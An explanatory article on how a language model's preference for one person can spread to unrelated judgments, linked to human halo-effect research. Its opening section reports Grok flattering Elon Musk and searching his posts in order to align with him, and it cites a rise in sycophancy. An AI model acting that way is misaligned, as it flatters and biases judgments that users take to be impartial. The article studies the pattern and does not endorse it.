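# Why a model's preference for one person spreads to unrelated judgments

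## What does it mean for a preference about one person to spread?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People increasingly use these models as judges, for example to pick the stronger of two job applicants or to grade an essay. A model's preference is a stable tendency to rate or choose one person or thing above others, whether or not the model feels anything. Developers may give a model a preference deliberately, or it may acquire one by accident. The preference may then spread beyond its original subject. For example, a model that learned to favor someone as a business leader may start to rate the same person highly as a cook. Psychologists call a similar effect in people the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person, or of one of their qualities, influences judgments of their other qualities.

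### Grok and Elon Musk

In November 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on X, kept putting Musk first. On November 19, someone asked whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, Grok said James had more raw athleticism but gave Musk the edge in "holistic fitness", because working 80 to 100 hours a week across several companies takes endurance. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* reports that the next day Grok picked Musk over the quarterback Peyton Manning for the 1998 NFL draft. Gizmodo's *11 Things Grok Says Elon Musk Does Better Than Anyone* collected replies that called him a better movie star than Tom Cruise and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. MobileSyrup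 (2025) reported that Grok also named Musk when the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked for the single greatest person in history.

In most of the replies, Grok brings up rockets, electric cars or long working hours, then stretches the quality in question until those things count toward it. It also gave Musk titles that few people would want. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists a reply that called him a better communist than Joseph Stalin. That reply is a little hard to explain if Grok simply had a high opinion of Musk, since a high opinion of a capitalist should not make him a better communist. A cruder habit, such as picking Musk whenever he is one of the options, would explain it just as well.

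Grok did not favor Musk in every answer. When asked about a fight with Mike Tyson, it answered that Tyson at his peak would overwhelm Musk physically, but then described how Musk might win with gadgets. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that the private version of the chatbot, away from X, favored James over Musk. Ten months earlier, according to Morris (2025) in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, Grok had answered no to the title question and listed misinformation and labor practices among the reasons.

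That Thursday, Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that people had worded their questions to make the model misbehave. Some users were certainly trying to get absurd answers by then, but Engadget pointed out that many of the questions were straightforward, and asking who is fitter does not seem adversarial. Posts with the replies began to disappear. Gizmodo found the whole bot offline the next morning, while Henry Moore, writing for the British broadcaster LBC, reported only that Grok had stopped answering comparisons between Musk and other people by Friday. xAI did not answer Engadget's questions.

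Nobody has publicly established the cause. One of several possible causes is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's question. xAI publishes prompts for Grok, and *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found nothing in them that clearly explained the praise, though the published prompts may not include everything the model receives.

Another possible cause is search. In July 2025, according to The Decoder, xAI admitted that when a user asked Grok 4 what it "thought", the model inferred that it should align with Musk or the company and searched for Musk's posts. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis, and didn't announce any retraining. The preference-like pattern came at least partly from what the model looked up while answering.

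Training is the third possible explanation, though the timing supports it only loosely. xAI announced a new version, Grok 4.1, on November 17, two days before the LeBron James reply, but xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a silent rollout of preliminary builds to a growing share of users from November 1. In the company's own tests, reported in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the sycophancy rate rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 or 0.23 for Grok 4.1, depending on whether the new model reasoned before answering. But that test measures how often a model goes along with a wrong answer suggested by any user, and it doesn't involve Musk.

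The replies that became public may also be unrepresentative, because people share the funniest screenshots. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James* reported that Grok "frequently" put Musk on top, and Moore wrote that it "always" did, but neither gave a count. The episode illustrates the pattern but is no evidence that fine-tuning produces it. Testing that requires deliberately training a model to prefer one person and measuring which other judgments change.

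### How a preference gets into a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next pieces slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

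The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest version, the examples are questions paired with good answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Other methods score the model's own answers and strengthen whatever led to high scores. Commercial developers combine these methods. For Grok 4.1, xAI lists supervised fine-tuning along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, from results that a program can verify, and from grades given by other models. xAI also used reinforcement learning to shape the model's style and personality, with reasoning models as the graders, because no program can check whether a personality is right.

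Preference optimization is the kind of fine-tuning that matters most here. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, one of them marked better, and training shifts the model toward the marked one. A common method, direct preference optimization or DPO, minimizes this quantity for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

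Here *x* is the question, *y_w* is the answer marked better, and *y_l* is the other answer. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model should stay to the starting model. The quantity shrinks when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one than it was in the starting model.

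Suppose that every pair in the data asks which of two people would run a company better, and the answer that names person A always carries the mark. Training will make the model choose A in such questions. The model uses the same weights to answer questions about cooking, so adjusting them for company questions can also change its answers about cooking. The formula doesn't penalize this unless the data also contain pairs about cooking.

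Researchers can measure a model's preferences by asking it to rate options on a scale or to choose between two of them. Choices are easier to compare. To measure the preference for option A, the researcher repeats the question with different alternatives and swaps the order of the names in case the model favors whichever comes first. A's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model chooses A. Win rates can also compare whole models. xAI reports that in blind tests during the November rollout, Grok 4.1 was preferred to its predecessor 64.78% of the time.

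### Three kinds of spread

A preference spreads across qualities when the favored person gets higher ratings on qualities that the preference did not concern. The Grok replies look like an example of this if we assume that the underlying preference concerned Musk as an engineer and entrepreneur. But if the model had somehow learned that Musk is best at everything, the preference already included fitness and comedy, and nothing spread. In an experiment there is no such doubt, because the researcher chose the training examples and knows that none of them mentioned cooking.

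A preference for one person can spread by association to people, products or ideas linked to that person. Gizmodo describes an amateur test that used Musk's claim that population decline brought down the Roman Empire. An X user who disagreed with Musk put the claim to Grok twice. Grok agreed when the user presented the claim as Musk's opinion but rejected it when the user presented it as Bill Gates's. The name appears to have made the difference, though two screenshots can't rule out chance. The test also doesn't show whether Musk's name made Grok more likely to agree or Gates's name made it less likely. A third version with no name would have helped to separate these.

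A change in the judge is the strangest of the three, because the question involves neither the person nor anything linked to the person. For example, the model trained to prefer A in business might grade anonymous students' essays on the French Revolution half a point higher than it did before the training. The training would have changed how the model judges in general. Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful, is a related effect.

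Outside the laboratory, it is very hard to establish that the judge has changed. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (October 2026) reported on a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, which asked Grok and a GPT model to recommend candidates in nearly 500 elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them. A preference for Musk that spread to unrelated judgments could have produced this lean, but so could any of three other things. Musk's political views are public, so the candidates are already linked to him. What Grok read on the web also seems to have mattered a great deal, since it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. The researchers also found extra, invisible instructions in some of the requests.

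### Measuring the spread

The spread ratio helps to compare experiments. It is the change in an untrained domain divided by the change in the trained one, with both changes measured against a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way on similar examples that lack the preference. If the preference is for person A, the control might be trained on the same questions about running companies, with A appearing just as often but marked as the better choice only about half the time.

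Take some invented numbers. After training, A wins 90% of business comparisons, against 52% in the control. In cooking, which the training never touched, A wins 65%, against 53% in the control. Then

$$\text{spread ratio} = \frac{65 - 53}{90 - 52} = \frac{12}{38} \approx 0.32$$

The model's judgment of A's cooking has shifted about a third as much as the judgment it was trained on. A ratio of zero would mean that the preference had not spread, and a ratio of one would mean that both judgments had shifted equally. The ratio could also be negative, if the model judged A's cooking less favorably after training.

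Comparing the trained model with the one it started from, instead of with the control, can overstate the spread. Suppose the original model chose A in 47% of business comparisons and 45% of cooking comparisons. The ratio would be 20/43, or about 0.47, which makes the spread look about one and a half times as large. The increase comes from effects of training that are unrelated to the preference. For example, fine-tuning on hundreds of comparisons that mention A may make the name more familiar to the model, and the control went through that as well. Assuming that an unbiased model would pick A half the time is no better, since most models may rate A a little above average anyway.

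The ratio is uncertain even with a good control. If each cooking figure comes from 200 independent comparisons, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the true ratio could plausibly lie between about 0.06 and 0.57. Two thousand comparisons would narrow that to roughly 0.24 to 0.39. These ranges cover only the noise in one pair of models. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so careful experimenters repeat the training as well as the questions.

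Win rates also have a ceiling of 100%. If A already wins 90% of the time in business, a stronger preference can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points. Log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses, have no ceiling, and using them gives a ratio of 0.24 instead of 0.32. Both figures are valid, but two experiments are comparable only if they use the same scale.

### When spread is a reasonable inference

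Some spread is reasonable, because good qualities are somewhat correlated. Running companies very well is evidence of planning and persistence, so a judge who learns that A does this should also expect A to manage a restaurant's budget competently. It is much weaker evidence that A has good knife skills. A general impression should count for even less when the judge has direct evidence. LeBron James's athletic record is public, for example, so Musk's working hours add very little to a comparison of their fitness.

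The ratio can't distinguish this inference from error. One way to separate them is to give the control the same information, as a description of a stranger with an outstanding business record, and then ask it the cooking questions. If the stranger wins 57% of the time, compared with 53% for A, then about 4 of the 12 points look like an ordinary inference from business success, and the remaining 8 are excess. Counting only the excess, the ratio falls to 8/38, or 0.21.

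The division is rough. It assumes that the training taught the model something equivalent to "A has an outstanding business record", but the pairs contained verdicts and perhaps no facts. It also assumes that the control's inference is correct. The control learned from human-written text, and if those writers expected too much of successful business people, its inference may well be too favorable too.

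## How does one impression of a person change people's other judgments of that person?

People tend to expect too much of someone they already think well of, and psychologists have studied this for more than a century. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it the halo effect in his 1920 paper *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying the separate scores that army officers gave their men for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He calculated how strongly the scores correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other.

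An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated 0.67 on average with flying ability, a fairly specialized skill. For three other raters, the average correlations between physique and the other qualities were lower, between 0.28 and 0.39.

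Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". They seem too high because physically impressive cadets are probably not that much brighter than the rest. Their evenness is arguably stronger evidence. Intelligence should help a man lead more than it improves his physique, so an accurate judge's ratings of intelligence should correlate much more strongly with leadership than with physique, but this judge's correlations were 0.58 and 0.51. Thorndike concluded that the officers thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every score. He couldn't confirm this from the ratings alone, because he didn't know how strongly the cadets' real qualities correlated.

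### Warm and cold

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Solomon Asch (1946) asked students to judge a made-up person. He read 90 students a list of the person's qualities: intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another 76 students heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". All the students then wrote a short sketch of the person and chose which word in each pair of opposites, such as generous and ungenerous, better described the person.

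The one word made a large difference to some of the choices. *The Significance of Impression Formation*, Psychology in Action's reanalysis of Asch's percentages, calculates that about 82 of the 90 students in the warm group chose "generous", compared with 6 of the 76 in the cold group. The warm group also judged the person happier, funnier, more sociable and more imaginative. But the two groups hardly differed on whether the person was honest, reliable, strong or persistent.

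Asch took this as evidence against the halo effect as Thorndike had described it. If warmth made everything about a person look better, people should also have judged the warm person more honest. In the reanalysis, the cold group was more likely than the warm group to call the person important, which general approval of the warm person can't easily explain.

Some of the qualities that stayed the same are weaker evidence against a spreading effect than they seem. Both lists described someone industrious, determined and cautious, and almost every student in both groups chose "serious", so warmth could hardly have raised that figure.

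Asch's own explanation was that qualities change each other's meaning. He gave one group of students the words kind, wise, honest, calm and strong, and another group cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm and strong, then asked for synonyms. Only the first group gave synonyms for "strong" like "fearless" and "helpful", and only the second gave ones like "ruthless" and "overbearing". The meaning of warmth also changed with the qualities listed beside it. When it appeared with obedient, weak and shallow, one student compared it to a dog's affection.

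Asch also found that the order of the qualities mattered. He read one group a list of six, from "intelligent" to "envious", and read another group the same list in reverse. Most students in the first group pictured an able person with some faults, while most in the second pictured someone whose problems held back their abilities. In another variation he left out "warm" and "cold", and 23 of 56 students still decided that the person was warm. Their other choices were almost identical to those of the students who had heard the word. People seem to fill in a missing quality and then treat it much like one they were given, although the students may equally have formed a good overall impression first and inferred the warmth from that.

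The contrast between "warm" and "cold" has held up fairly well. Kelley (1950), in *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions*, had 55 male students judge a real man in their classroom whom none of them had met. Those who had read beforehand that he was very warm judged him more considerate and sociable than those who had read that he was rather cold. Nauts and colleagues (2014), in a replication also titled *Forming Impressions of Personality*, assigned 1,023 people online to one of seven trait lists. They scored each written description by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. The average was 3.24 for the warm person and 1.77 for the cold one, while swapping "polite" for "blunt" made no detectable difference.

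Textbooks took Asch's experiment to show that warmth matters more than any other quality, and this is the idea that failed to replicate. Only 19.5% of the people who saw the warm list ranked "warm" as most important to their impression, while 55.3% chose "intelligent". FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a database of replications, therefore lists the outcome as failed. But Nauts and colleagues point out that Asch never said warmth came first. He thought its importance depended on the rest of the list, and their data showed that it did.

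### One instructor, two interviews

Asch's students had only a few adjectives describing a person, so they had to guess from a general impression whether the person was generous. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) investigated whether a general impression would also make people misjudge something they could observe directly, which would be much more surprising.

Researchers filmed two interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a noticeable French accent. In one he was friendly, enthusiastic and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't otherwise be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version, about seven minutes long. They then rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, and the average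 was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but a large majority of the cold group found it irritating.

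The instructor may really have looked better when he acted friendly, since friendly people smile more. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the versions. That is a good control for those two qualities, though a sample of 34 could miss a modest difference. The silent tapes couldn't control for his accent, and he may have spoken a little more harshly when playing the cold role.

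The wording of the question also matters, because students rated how they would feel about each characteristic if they took a course from this man. Someone who expects to dislike the course might reasonably predict that the accent will become annoying, without hearing it any differently. So the experiment shows convincingly that liking changed how appealing people found things they could see and hear for themselves, but it is less clear that liking changed what they perceived. And because there was no neutral interview, we can't tell how much warmth raised the ratings and how much coldness lowered them.

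The students were largely unaware of this effect. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. The researchers asked another 56 the reverse, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had watched the cold version said all three had made them like him less. This is roughly the opposite of what the experimenters had arranged, since the tapes differed in the instructor's behavior.

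In interviews afterward, most students stuck to their denials, some of them heatedly. One insisted that she had judged his looks "before he even began talking". Nisbett and Wilson concede that the cold group could have been partly right, because the accent may have been unattractive in itself and put people off. But in that case, the warm group was wrong to think the accent had made no difference to them. Either way, a judge's sincere account of their reasons is poor evidence that there was no halo effect.

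### Beauty, and what it doesn't improve

Psychologists have studied physical attractiveness more than any other source of halos, partly because photographs make it easy to vary. In 1972, Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster showed 60 students photographs of people who were attractive, average or unattractive. The students expected the attractive people to have better personalities, happier marriages and more prestigious jobs, but to be worse parents.

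That exception was part of a pattern. Eagly and colleagues (1991) combined the results of many such experiments and found only a moderate average effect, which varied a lot from study to study. Much of the variation depended on which quality people were judging. Attractiveness made the largest difference to judgments of social competence, a middling difference to judgments of intellectual competence, adjustment and potency (roughly, how forceful someone seems), and almost none to judgments of integrity or concern for others. For some qualities the effect reverses. Rougier, De Houwer and colleagues (2023), in *From Halo to Conditioning and Back Again*, cite earlier work in which participants judged attractive people to be vainer and less likely to stay faithful to a partner.

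The near-zero result for integrity is not entirely settled. Klebl and colleagues (2022) reported that people attributed moral qualities to attractive faces more readily than they attributed other good qualities. Carlota Batres and Victor Shiramizu (2022) used ratings from 45 countries and found that more attractive faces seemed more trustworthy, intelligent, responsible and sociable in all 11 world regions they compared. Raters who see only a face have little else to base a judgment of trustworthiness on, which may make the halo larger than it would be for a colleague or a neighbor. Eagly and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether people had other information about the individual. Attractiveness halos seem to be widespread, but how far they extend to moral judgments probably depends on the method.

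*What is good is beautiful (and what isn't, isn't)* (He et al., 2022) found that beliefs about a person's moral goodness affect how beautiful the person seems, and that how beautiful the person seems affects beliefs about their moral goodness.

David Landy and Harold Sigall (1974) tested how much a writer's looks affect a grade when the grader can read the writer's work. Sixty male students graded an essay on a scale from 1 to 9. Some saw a photograph of an attractive woman who had supposedly written it, some saw a photograph of an unattractive woman, and some saw no photograph.

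| Essay | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poorly written | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

When the essay was good, a photograph of an attractive author raised its rating by only a tenth of a point compared with no photograph, while a photograph of an unattractive author lowered it by seven tenths. The comparison with no photograph shows that most of the gap between the two was a penalty for being unattractive. The photographs mattered much more when the essay was bad, plausibly because a weak essay leaves more to interpretation, and a reader can decide whether a clumsy paragraph hides a decent idea. Strictly speaking, readers were judging the woman's work rather than the woman herself.

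### Why would the ratings move together?

Researchers have offered several explanations of the halo effect, which make different predictions about how an impression spreads to other judgments. Suppose an employer greatly admires someone's business record and must judge that person's budgeting, cooking and accent.

One explanation is that the employer forms a general impression that the person is impressive, and this raises every rating. Ratings of budgeting, cooking and accent should all rise, whether or not those traits are relevant to business. This was Thorndike's view, and Nisbett and Wilson's results fit it well, because being respectful to students has no obvious bearing on the quality of a man's accent.

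A second explanation is that people infer other qualities directly from one conspicuous quality, without an overall feeling in between. The employer thinks "successful in business" and infers whatever seems to follow from it. Ratings of budgeting should then rise a lot, ratings of cooking a little, and ratings of the accent not at all. Asch's results seem to fit this explanation better, since warmth changed judgments of generosity but not of honesty. The attractiveness findings do too. According to Rougier and colleagues, the usual explanation for those findings is that people hold *implicit personality theories*, or beliefs about which qualities go together. Someone who believes that attractive people are sociable but vain will rate them as more sociable and also more vain, a combination that a general good feeling would be unlikely to produce.

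Another possible explanation is that raters don't tell the qualities apart. An officer who has no clear idea of the difference between "leadership" and "character" will give similar scores for both, even if he has no general opinion of the man. In that case, only qualities that are easy to confuse should rise together. The employer might overrate the person's budgeting because it sounds like business, but would have no such reason to overrate the cooking. This may well explain part of the pattern on long rating forms with vague headings. It doesn't explain much about Thorndike's cadets, though, since intelligence and physique are hard to mix up and their ratings still correlated at 0.51. It also doesn't explain the ratings of the Belgian instructor, because people don't confuse an accent with a personality.

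These explanations are compatible, and none covers all of the results. Nisbett and Wilson changed almost everything about how a man treated people, which is likely to produce a strong overall feeling, whereas Asch changed only one word in a list of seven. The first kind of change probably produces mostly a general impression and the second mostly particular inferences, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

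### True correlation and halo error

Sometimes the inference is reasonable, though all of the explanations assume it is an error. PsyPost's *Early physical attractiveness predicts a more socially effective personality in adulthood* reports that more attractive children had a slight tendency to grow into more socially effective adults, so a judge who expected a small difference would be right.

William Cooper's 1981 review *Ubiquitous Halo* distinguishes two possible sources of correlation between ratings. Part of the correlation may be true, meaning that the qualities really go together in the people rated, and the rest may be halo error, which the rater adds. Someone who has only the ratings can't separate the two.

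Suppose two officers in different regiments each rate four men from 1 to 10 and happen to give identical ratings. Assume also that both have judged intelligence perfectly and that we know how well each man actually leads.

| Man | Rated intelligence | Rated leadership | Actual leadership, first regiment | Actual leadership, second regiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
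| R | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| S | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The two officers' forms are identical, and the ratings of intelligence and leadership on them correlate at 0.6. In the first regiment the real qualities also correlate at 0.6, and the officer made no mistakes. In the second regiment the real correlation is zero. That officer took two points from P, the least intelligent man, and gave two extra points to S, the most intelligent, so the correlation in his ratings is entirely halo error.

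A low correlation doesn't prove that there is no halo, either. Suppose that a rater's general impression adds the same amount to both ratings of a person, and that this amount is unrelated to the person's real qualities. Each rating also contains some random error. The correlation between the ratings is then

$$r = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h + e}$$

where ρ is the true correlation, *h* is how much the general impression varies from one person to the next, and *e* is how much the random error varies. Both *h* and *e* are variances, on a scale where each real quality has a variance of 1. With a true correlation of 0.6, a moderate halo of *h* = 0.5 and careless rating of *e* = 1, the result is 1.1/2.5, or 0.44. The rater has a real halo, but the ratings correlate *less* than the qualities do, because carelessness has hidden it.

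For decades, many researchers nevertheless treated high correlations as a sign of bad rating. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) trace the practice to the years just after Thorndike's paper, when halo became a standard criterion for judging ratings. By that standard, the accurate officer in the example is as bad a rater as the inaccurate one. Some attempts to reduce halo train raters to spread out their scores, which could make the accurate officer's ratings less accurate.

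In 1993 Kevin Murphy, Robert Jako and Rebecca Anhalt reviewed this research and concluded that every major element of the usual conception of halo error was wrong or problematic. They proposed that applied researchers stop using halo measures as an outcome, since nobody had managed to separate true from illusory halo and the practical harm was often unclear. Their criticism concerns inferring halo from correlations in workplace ratings. It mostly doesn't apply to experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's, which change the impression while keeping the person the same. Aditya Gulati and colleagues also kept the person the same, using beauty filters to make faces in photographs more attractive. Their 2,748 participants rated the same individuals as more intelligent and trustworthy with the filter than without it, although the filter couldn't have changed anyone's actual intelligence.

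Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can compare ratings from several people who know the same person. If someone really is better than average at everything, independent raters should agree about it. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) uses this argument against the theory that one general factor of good personality makes some people calmer, more sociable, more agreeable and more conscientious than others. Such a factor appears in the ratings that any one person gives but mostly disappears when different raters are compared, which suggests that it comes from the rater. The PsyPost finding therefore needs some caution, because the link with childhood looks was mostly with a broad factor of the same kind.

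Agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they are right when the same halo effect could bias them all. People around the world largely agree about which faces are attractive, so a hundred strangers could all overrate a handsome man's intelligence, and someone could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

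## When does liking a person change people's judgments of other things?

When students disliked the accent of Nisbett and Wilson's cold instructor, they were still judging the instructor. Liking or disliking a person can also change how people judge other things and other people. Someone may like a phone more because a person they admire carries it, or distrust a stranger because of who the stranger spends time with.

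Psychologists study this as *evaluative conditioning*, which Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) define as a change in liking that results from pairing things. In a typical experiment, participants see a neutral face several times alongside a face they already like, then rate the neutral face again. They usually rate it higher than a similar face shown with neutral faces, even though they have learned nothing else about it. Rougier and colleagues explain that evaluative conditioning differs from the halo effect because the same quality, usually likability, passes to a different person or thing.

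*Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer, 2018) reports five preregistered experiments with 747 people in total. In all five, people's liking for something changed when it was paired with something else they already liked or disliked.

### A friend of a friend

Liking may also continue past the first thing it reaches. Walther (2002), in *Guilty by Mere Association*, gives the example of Mary, who sees two strangers, Peter and Paul, spending time together at a conference. Later she sees Paul talking with Marc, whom she dislikes. If Mary now likes Peter less, her dislike of Marc has reached Peter through Paul, although she never saw Peter and Marc together. Walther calls this the spreading attitude effect, and tested it in five experiments with students in Heidelberg. The first had four steps:

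1. Each student rated 90 photographs of men's faces on a scale from −100 (disliked) to 100 (liked). A computer then picked out faces that this student found roughly neutral and a face that the student liked very much.
2. Two of the neutral faces, which we can call Peter and Paul, appeared one after the other, five times.
3. Paul's face appeared five more times, now followed by the liked face. Peter's face did not appear.
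4. The student rated the faces again.

For comparison, another neutral face went through the same steps as Peter's, except that its partner later appeared with a neutral face instead of a liked one. Students rated Peter's face higher than the comparison face, but the evidence was weak. Only 19 students were in this comparison, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in Peter's favor about 6% of the time. Walther counted only gaps in the predicted direction, but most researchers would count gaps in both directions, which raises the figure to about 11%.

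The second experiment used disliked faces with 20 students, and the dislike spread to Peter about as convincingly as the liking had. The third used ten pairings instead of five and gave a clearer result, and the effect didn't fade when the faces appeared alone five times afterward. The fourth reversed the order, so that Paul appeared with a liked or disliked face before he appeared with a new neutral one. The new face took on some of Paul's value, though the liked and disliked conditions differed reliably only from each other, not from the neutral condition. In the fifth, the liking spread more strongly among students who had to keep an eight-digit number in mind throughout than among the rest.

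Across all five experiments, the effect averaged 0.45 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 0.63. That is a moderate effect, and it was in the predicted direction in every experiment. But the samples were small and the statistical tests were lenient, so the true effect could easily be smaller.

It now looks doubtful that attitudes spread without people noticing. Walther thought they did, because hardly any of the students could describe the pairings afterward. But evaluative conditioning mostly fails to appear when experimenters flash pictures too briefly for people to take in the pairings. It also fails to appear in several experiments that kept people busy with another task, although Walther found the opposite with the eight-digit number. The best-known demonstration of conditioning without awareness, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001, has done poorly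 in a replication with 1,478 adults. The replication found a small effect under the original rule for deciding who had noticed the pairings, and none under three other rules. These findings all concern ordinary conditioning, not the extra step from Paul to Peter. For that step, one replication of a similar size would be stronger evidence than the five small experiments.

Whether people notice the pairings affects how reasonable their reaction is. In ordinary life, the company people keep is some evidence about them, so Mary might sensibly wonder about Peter. Walther's students didn't have this reason, because they had read in the instructions that the computer selected the pictures at random. But they were only reporting how much they liked a face, and it's hard to call liking a face incorrect.

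Rougier and colleagues tested whether pairing also changes more specific judgments. They showed people an averagely attractive face with either a very attractive or an unattractive one, then asked about qualities such as how sociable the person with the average face was. The attractive companion affected these ratings, especially for qualities that people already associate with good looks. People therefore seem to have been drawing on their beliefs about attractive people, not just transferring a good feeling from one face to the other. This is a spread both by association and across qualities. The evidence is also better than Walther's, since it comes from a preregistered series of six experiments, four of which used pairing, with 1,050 people.

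Liking one person can make people like another just because the two belong to the same group. *Generalization Effects in Evaluative Conditioning* opens with the example of two Syrian refugees, Naja and Mouath, who helped clean up a Bavarian town after a flood in 2016. A reader who likes them for helping will probably also think a little better of Hamit, another Syrian refugee, who may not have been there.

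### Asking a political ally about shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested in *Epistemic spillovers* whether a favorable view of someone would affect a decision with money at stake. They asked Americans to sort colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule connected a shape's appearance to its label, so nobody could get good at the task. Between shapes, participants gave their opinions on political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics.

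After each answer, participants saw the answer of one of four sources, which were presented as other people but were computer programs, each represented by a picture of an animal. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one got 80% of the shapes right and the other 50%, which is no better than guessing. Participants then rated how competent each source was at the shape task, from 0 to 100. In the last stage, they sorted 120 new shapes, and for each one they chose which of two sources to consult before giving a final answer. They expected a bonus that depended on their performance. If they had no preference, they would have consulted each source 25% of the time.

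| Source | Competence, experiment 1 | Competence, experiment 2 | Consulted, experiment 1 | Consulted, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ally, accurate | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Political ally, guessing | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Political opponent, accurate | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Political opponent, guessing | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

Political agreement raised the competence ratings by 9 to 13 points, while accuracy raised them by only 4 to 7. In both experiments, people rated a political ally who was guessing as better with shapes than an opponent who was usually right. In the first experiment, they also consulted that ally more often than the accurate opponent. The gap in the second experiment, 27% to 23%, was in the same direction but small enough to be chance.

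Participants also gave more weight to their allies' answers. In the first experiment, when a source they consulted disagreed with them, they switched their answer 57% of the time for the ally who guessed and 42% for the opponent who guessed. Politics made much less difference when the sources were accurate, with participants switching 62% of the time for the ally and 58% for the opponent.

Most of this effect looks like error rather than reasonable inference. Someone who believes that people with sensible politics are sharper in general might expect an ally to be slightly better at classifying shapes. But participants had seen each source classify 20 shapes, and the accurate opponent got about 16 right while the guessing ally got about 10. Twenty answers is a small sample, but a difference of six should still outweigh any sensible guess based on views about the voting age.

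The effect may be larger in the experiment than elsewhere. Before rating anyone's competence, participants had to answer twelve questions about which of two sources was more similar to them, and only those who got at least eleven right continued. This removed 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. Everyone who remained had noticed the political pattern and had just answered twelve questions about it. There was also no politically neutral source, so the ratings don't show how much of the effect comes from trust in allies and how much from distrust of opponents.

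### A president's policies and a president's dog

Both kinds of experiment used strangers, but some political scientists have studied feelings about one famous person. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used Donald Trump. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, he had made statements on both sides of a range of controversial issues, so the experimenters could truthfully attribute either a liberal or a conservative position to him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to adopt the position attributed to him, whether it was liberal or conservative.

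Barber and Pope (2023) replicated the result in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which asked 978 people about 20 policies. They randomly varied whether each question said that Trump took the liberal side, said that he took the conservative side, or didn't mention his position. They scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, learning that Trump took the liberal side raised the average by 0.22, equivalent to 11 in every 100 of them switching from opposition to support. Among Republicans who didn't care about the issue at all, it rose by 0.32. The pattern reversed when Trump took the conservative side. Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 in the conservative direction, while those who didn't care moved only 0.06, which could be chance.

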